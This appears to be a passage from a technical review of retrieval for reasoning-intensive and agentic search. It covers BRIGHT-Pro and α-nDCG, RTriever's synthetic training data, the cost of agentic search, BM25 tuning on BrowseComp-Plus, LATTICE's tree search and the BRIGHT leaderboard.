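BRIGHT is poorly suited to testing this because most of its StackExchange queries have gold passages from only one or two pages. An agent that collects evidence from five good sources may get credit for only one. Zhao and colleagues therefore rebuilt the StackExchange part as BRIGHT-Pro, which has 739 queries.

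For each query, an expert in the field listed the points that a sound answer needs, called aspects, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Dividing the ratings by their sum gives weights that add up to 1. One Biology query asks whether Neanderthals needed vitamin C in their diet, and has four aspects:

| Aspect | Weight | Gold passages |
|---|---|---|
| Making vitamin C requires a particular enzyme | 0.27 | 2 |
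| Monkeys, apes and humans have a broken copy of its gene | 0.27 | 1 |
| The gene broke about 61 to 63 million years ago | 0.27 | 1 |
| Neanderthals belong to the same lineage | 0.18 | 1 |

The experts also reviewed BRIGHT's gold passages. They discarded those that gave no explicit evidence for any aspect, merged fragments of the same page, and searched the web for more passages. Each query now has an average of 7.1 gold passages and 3.7 aspects.

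A second expert checked every query. Independent reviewers also re-rated the aspects for a sample of 50 queries, and their ratings of how much each aspect matters agreed well with the originals (weighted kappa of 0.742). This doesn't show that two experts would split a question into the same aspects.

The main score, α-nDCG, gives less credit to a passage if earlier results have already covered its aspect. The gain at rank $r$ is

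$$G(r)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{rel}_{rj}\,(1-\alpha)^{C_j(r-1)}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of aspect $j$, $\mathrm{rel}_{rj}$ is 1 if the passage at rank $r$ supports that aspect and 0 otherwise, and $C_j(r-1)$ counts the earlier passages that supported it. With $\alpha=0.5$, each repeat earns half as much as the one before. The rest works as in ordinary nDCG.

Suppose one retriever returns the two passages about the enzyme at ranks 1 and 2, and nothing else of use in its first five results. Its credits are

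$$0.27+\frac{0.27\times 0.5}{\log_2 3}=0.27+0.085=0.355$$

Another retriever returns one passage about the enzyme and then the one that dates the mutation. It gets 0.27 + 0.27 × 0.631 = 0.440. The best possible ranking of the five gold passages gets 0.705, so the first retriever scores 50 and the second scores 62. Ordinary nDCG would give both 55.

### How the retrievers compare

Zhao and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In one, each of 13 retrievers searched once with the original query, and the score covered the first 25 results. In the other, GPT-5-mini searched for exactly three rounds on a sample of 175 queries, reading five passages per round. After each round it wrote an answer based only on what it had found, and GPT-5 graded the answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. The table shows eight of the retrievers.

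| Retriever | Original query | Agent, round 1 | Agent, round 3 | Answer quality, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner | 68.0 | 56.7 | 63.0 | 4.31 |
| Diver, first version | 59.9 | 46.8 | 53.1 | 4.29 |
| RTriever | 55.3 | 44.2 | 50.8 | 4.25 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 52.7 | 4.23 |
| Instructor-XL | 46.3 | 35.2 | 43.5 | 4.14 |
| BM25 | 40.3 | 44.5 | 51.5 | 4.12 |
| ReasonIR | 41.0 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 4.11 |
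| GritLM | 44.1 | 40.3 | 47.1 | 4.07 |

The first column isn't comparable with the next two, which cover fewer results and fewer queries.

ReasonIR ranks surprisingly low in the first column, coming eleventh of the 13 on BRIGHT-Pro but sixth on BRIGHT. Zhao and colleagues blame its training data, which pairs each query with a single relevant passage and so never rewards covering several aspects. But they describe Diver's training data the same way, and two versions of Diver come second and third. A simpler explanation is that BRIGHT-Pro leaves out the coding and theorem datasets, and ReasonIR's hard training queries had helped almost only on the theorem datasets.

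Zhao and colleagues also report ordinary nDCG over the same 25 results, and it ranks all 13 retrievers in the same order as α-nDCG. Retrievers that find more gold passages evidently also cover more aspects. The new score therefore doesn't seem to be why the order differs from BRIGHT's. The differences must come from the choice of datasets, the new gold passages and the longer result list.

BM25 compares much better with other retrievers when an agent does the searching. It ranks twelfth with the original queries, but fourth of the ten retrievers in the agent test after one round. Its score then rises from 44.5 to 51.5 by the third round. Zhao and colleagues attribute BM25's improvement to the concrete keywords in the agent's follow-up queries, but its 7.0-point gain over those rounds is ordinary, since the other nine retrievers gained between 6.3 and 8.2 points. Most of BM25's improvement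 relative to the others probably came in the first round, because GPT-5-mini writes that query too.

BM25's score also depends on which model writes the queries. When Zhao and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen3.5, an open model with 122 billion parameters, BM25 scored only 33.0 after the first round and ranked eighth of ten. BGE-Reasoner scored 56.4, almost the same as with GPT-5-mini.

After three rounds of search, the retrievers' scores range from 43.5 to 63.0, but the average grades of the answers range only from 4.07 to 4.31. If the grades have a standard deviation of about 0.8, the 95% interval around an average over 175 answers is about ±0.12, so most of these retrievers are hard to tell apart by answer quality. Searching more made a bigger difference than the choice of retriever. The lowest average grade after three rounds, 4.07, is higher than the highest after one round, 3.95.

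When GPT-5-mini could decide when to stop searching, the grades were even closer together, ranging from 4.35 to 4.51. The number of search rounds varied more, averaging 5.1 with BGE-Reasoner, 5.7 with BM25 and 7.1 with Instructor-XL. In this setting a better retriever mainly saves time and money, because the agent makes up for a worse one by searching longer.

### Training for complementary evidence

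Zhao and colleagues trained their own embedding model, RTriever, for this kind of search. They had a language model rewrite short web searches from MS MARCO as long posts, each by an invented person with some background. For questions that need more than a single fact, the language model then wrote a full answer, split the answer's reasoning into two or three aspects that don't overlap, and wrote one passage for each aspect.

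Suppose the original search is "why do leaves change colour". The rewritten query might come from a park guide who has to tell visitors why some autumns are redder than others. One relevant passage could explain how green pigment breaks down, and another how cold, sunny weather promotes red pigment. The model also writes a hard negative for each relevant passage. It is given summaries of the relevant passages and instructed to leave out a specific piece of evidence. One hard negative might be a calendar of the best weeks to see autumn leaves in each region.

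Zhao and colleagues generated 140,000 such sets and used them to train Qwen3-Embedding-4B with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The resulting model, RTriever, scores 27.7 on BRIGHT and 55.3 on BRIGHT-Pro. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has twice as many parameters, scores 23.7 and 49.5. None of the training text comes from BRIGHT's corpora, so RTriever's result is better evidence than ReasonEmbed's 38.1 that training on generated queries helps a model search unfamiliar collections.

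It is weaker evidence for training on aspects. Each training step used one relevant passage and one hard negative per query, chosen at random from the set, so the loss never compared a group of passages that covers every aspect with a group that repeats one. Longer queries and careful negatives might have produced the same gain.

### Two searches that went wrong

Zhao and colleagues also read the 175 searches that GPT-5-mini ran with RTriever when it could choose when to stop. One was for a question from a user who couldn't find the Apply Force Torque tool in Gazebo Garden, a version of a robot simulator. The tool is in a list behind the toolbar's "Plugins" button. In 13 rounds, RTriever found neither of the two passages that explain this. It kept returning tutorials for an older version and pages about other ways to apply a force. GPT-5-mini answered that the tool wasn't part of Gazebo Garden,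 and GPT-5 gave the answer the lowest grade.

Another user asks what the value 317 means in a column of climate data labelled EMXT, and whether there is a better way to get monthly figures for the United States from 1992 to 2012. The agent correctly explained that EMXT is the highest temperature of the month. But all seven of its searches were about the label and its units, and none were for the datasets that would have answered the second question. The answer covered half of the weighted aspects and got a 3.

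A better retriever could have made the first search succeed, but it could hardly have helped with the second, because the agent never searched for the missing passages.

### What the loop adds and what it costs

Comparing an agent with a single search that uses the same embedding model shows how much the loop itself contributes. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with an agent built at NVIDIA. The agent starts with the results for the original query, which show it what kind of documents the corpus contains. It can then search, write down its thoughts, or submit a final ranked list. If it fails before submitting a list, for instance because it has run out of room for more text, the system merges the results of its searches by reciprocal rank fusion.

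The table shows nDCG@10 on BRIGHT. The 3-billion-parameter embedding model was trained for reasoning tasks, and the 1-billion-parameter model is a general one.

| Embedding model | One search | Agent with gpt-oss-120b | Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-nemotron-1b | 19.6 | 33.9 | not tested |
| llama-nv-reasoning-3b | 38.3 | 41.3 | 50.8 |

With the stronger language model, the loop added 12.5 points on BRIGHT and 4.9 on ViDoRe v3, a benchmark of business documents in six languages. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues give the average of the two, 8.7 points, as their main result.

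Repeated search by gpt-oss-120b narrowed the gap between the general and specialised embedding models on BRIGHT from 18.7 points to 7.4. But the specialised model scored 38.3 with a single search, more than the general model scored with repeated search. Training the embedding model would therefore have been the better upgrade here, and it takes far less compute to run.

On ViDoRe v3, an agentic search took 107.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for a single search. Each query used 764,100 tokens of input and 5,800 of output. The input is large because the model receives the whole conversation again at every step. If each of nine searches adds 10,000 tokens of results, the model processes 10,000 tokens after the first search, 20,000 after the second and 90,000 after the ninth, for a total of 450,000. Other factors also affect input size, since Opus 4.5 searched 9.2 times per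 query and gpt-oss-120b 2.4 times, but both used about 760,000 input tokens.

More searching doesn't always help. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether systems can find papers that inspire new research, and the agents it tested did no better than plain retrieval. About half of the gold papers never appeared in any of an agent's searches. Of those that did appear, about two-thirds came from the first search, which used the query as written. In one case, the retriever ranked two gold papers first and fifth, but one agent kept only one of them in its final list and another kept neither.

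The difference from BRIGHT may arise because the right passage is easier to recognise in BRIGHT. A model can recognise that a page about soluble salts answers the flowerpot question. It is much harder to tell whether a paper will give someone a new idea, and if the model can't recognise a useful paper, searching again gives it more chances to make mistakes.

### Whether lexical search is enough

An embedding model may be unnecessary if the language model can supply the right search terms. Most of the evidence comes from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), a benchmark of 830 hard research questions with a fixed corpus of about 100,000 web documents, which average more than 5,000 words. In the original tests, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and it needed fewer searches with the embedding model.

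Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Piika*, argue that these tests underestimated BM25. Their agent, Piika, raised GPT-5's accuracy with BM25 from 58.3% to 74.6%, while the embedding-based agent got 73.0%. Both baselines are a little higher than in the original tests because a different model judged the answers. The whole benchmark cost \$95 to run with Piika, about 11 cents per question, and \$361 with the embedding-based agent. With GPT-5.5, Piika reached 83.1%.

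An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026), describes two changes that made the difference, one of which is the interface. The older agents received the top five documents from every search. Piika stores up to 1,000 results per search and shows the model excerpts from the first five. The model can then look further down the list or open a document.

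The other change is to the constants in BM25. With the software's default of $k_1=0.9$, ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length count 1.7 times as much as one. That suits short passages, where repeating a word adds little evidence that the passage is relevant. In a document of several thousand words, a single mention may be incidental, so repetition is better evidence of relevance. Hsu and colleagues set $k_1$ to 25, at which ten occurrences count 7.4 times as much as one, and corrected fully for document length. On a sample of 100 questions with GPT-5.4, these settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82%.

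That last result counts against the claim that the retriever hardly matters. Changing two constants in the retriever raised the score by 18 points with the same model and tools. This is better evidence that BM25 had been badly set up for long documents than that agents can do well with any retriever.

The comparison with embeddings is also incomplete, because Hsu and colleagues didn't test Piika with an embedding model. In the older agents, where only the retriever changed, GPT-5 did 14.7 points better with embeddings. The embedding-based agent's searches also returned 79.0% of the documents needed to answer the questions, while GPT-5 saw excerpts from only 62.7% of them with Piika. Piika's headline figure for GPT-5.5, 94.7%, counts every needed document among the 1,000 stored results, most of which the model never looked at. An embedding model might well work better in Piika than BM25 does.

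The choice of language model affected accuracy more than the choice of retriever. With BM25 and the same tools, accuracy ranged from 54.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 83.1% with GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7, which cost nearly as much to run as GPT-5.5, reached 69.8%. When the evidence didn't support a guess, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and go back to the clues in the question, while Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the same wrong candidate. The agent that searched seven times for the meaning of EMXT got stuck in a similar way.

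*Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) reports a similar result for code. It measured how often an agent edited exactly the files that the correct fix changes. The choice of language model affected this rate far more than the choice of search tool. The rate ranged from 3% to 30% across four models, but that comparison used only 30 tasks, so the range is from one success to nine.

Corpus size may also favour BM25. *BM25 Wins at Scale* concludes that lexical retrieval is the strongest default as a corpus grows, and that agents work best when they start from a ranked list. *ScholarCatalyst* offers some support for the second point. An agent that wrote its own text-matching commands instead of using the retriever kept only 8% of the gold papers that the retriever could find.

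Repeated search may not be necessary. Yang, Ma and colleagues built a system that is designed around a single lexical query and uses Wikipedia's categories to choose the words. On 232 hard questions and a corpus of 25.6 million Wikipedia documents, it found more of the relevant documents than agents that searched over several rounds, though its first ten results still included only 15.3% of them.

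None of these benchmarks requires the kind of inference that BRIGHT does. A BrowseComp-Plus question gives several clues about an obscure person or event. The documents that answer it usually contain names and dates that an agent can search for once it has a candidate, which is ideal for BM25. Hsu and colleagues limit their claim to this benchmark and write that BM25 isn't "enough everywhere". More relevant here is BRIGHT-Pro, where BM25 was competitive when one language model ran the searches and near the bottom when another did.

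### A model that walks through the corpus

In all of these systems, the retriever still decides which passages the model reads. Gupta, Chang and colleagues (2025) removed the retriever in *LLM-guided Hierarchical Search for End-to-end Reasoning Intensive Retrieval*. Their system, LATTICE, arranges the corpus as a tree. The passages are the leaves, and every branching point has a short description of what lies below it. A language model starts at the top and uses these descriptions to choose which branches to follow.

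A language model also builds the tree. It first summarises each passage at five lengths, from two to 32 words. It then divides the whole corpus by sorting the shortest summaries into at most 10 to 20 topics. It divides each topic in the same way, using longer summaries as the groups get smaller. For the StackExchange datasets, Gupta and colleagues first grouped the passages by the page they came from. A corpus of about 100,000 passages takes around six hours to organise.

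During a search, the model reads the descriptions below a branching point and scores each from 0 to 1. A description can get a lower score just because it appears beside a very good one, so the model also sees some items it has scored before, and the system estimates how generous each round of scoring was and corrects for it. On Biology, leaving out these reference items lowered nDCG@10 from 69.5 to 46.9. The priority of a point $v$ combines its corrected score $\hat s_v$ with the priority of the point above it:

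$$\hat p(v)=\tfrac12\,\hat p(\text{parent of }v)+\tfrac12\,\hat s_v$$

The top of the tree has a priority of 1. For the question about insects and lamps, suppose the model gives "light and vision" a score of 0.9 and "theories of behaviour" 0.8. Their priorities are 0.95 and 0.90, so the search enters "light and vision" first. If the best topic inside is about lamp design and scores 0.2, its priority is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.58. "Theories of behaviour" now has the highest priority, so the search enters it next. In practice, LATTICE explores two points at a time for 20 rounds.

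LATTICE scores 46.7 on BRIGHT with Gemini 3 Flash and no training for the task. Adding scores from BM25 and an embedding model raises this to 49.1. Gupta and colleagues also compared LATTICE with a reranker that used the same language model and prompt on 300 candidates from BGE-Reasoner. The reranker was better when both could process only a little text, since it started from a good list. With more text, the reranker had no gold passages left to find among its candidates, while LATTICE kept improving and finished 5.3 points ahead on Biology, 5.0 on Robotics, 3.8 on Earth Science and 0.7 on Economics.

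Some of this lead may come from grouping passages by page. BRIGHT's StackExchange queries have about four gold passages per gold page, so a model that finds one of them in the tree will find the others next to it. An ordinary retriever has to find each one separately. Documents outside BRIGHT also have pages and sections, so LATTICE is using real information, but the benefit is unusually large on BRIGHT.

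LATTICE does worse when the corpus changes from query to query. For LeetCode, AoPS and the TheoremQA questions, BRIGHT excludes a different set of passages for each query, often more than 10,000. The descriptions in the tree still cover the excluded passages and can lead the model to a branch where nothing useful is left. On LeetCode, LATTICE scores 22.9, while the full Diver system scores 32.5. A search costs 38 cents with Gemini 3 Flash and 11 cents with the open model Qwen3.5-27B. On five of the StackExchange datasets, Gemini averages 59.6 and Qwen averages 56.7.

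### The top of the BRIGHT leaderboard

In June 2025, XRR2, which reranks BM25's results, led Su and colleagues' leaderboard with a score of 40.3. By 13 March 2026, INF-X-Retriever led with 63.4 and NVIDIA's agent was second with 50.9. The table compares these two systems' scores with the best published scores for other types of system.

| Type of system | Example | BRIGHT score |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed query and one embedding search | INF-X-Retriever | 63.4 |
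| Agentic search | NVIDIA's agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.9 |
| Tree search combined with BM25 and embeddings | LATTICE, combined version | 49.1 |
| Rewriting, several retrievers and rerankers | Diver, third version | 46.8 |
| Tree search alone | LATTICE | 46.7 |
| Embedding model alone | llama-nv-reasoning-3b | 38.3 |
| | ReasonEmbed, 8B | 38.1 |
| Lexical retrieval alone | BM25 | 14.5 |

Apart from the first row, systems that use a language model more heavily in each search score higher. NVIDIA's agent scores 12.6 points higher than its own embedding model, but on ViDoRe v3 this kind of repeated search took about 160 times as long as a single search.

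INF-X-Retriever breaks the pattern by a wide margin with a single search. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested it on another benchmark, ViDoRe v3, where it scored 51.0 and their agent scored 69.2. Giving INF-X-Retriever the agent's embedding model closed part of that gap, raising its score to 62.3. The same embedding model scores 64.4 when it searches with the original queries, so condensing the queries made the search worse on these documents.
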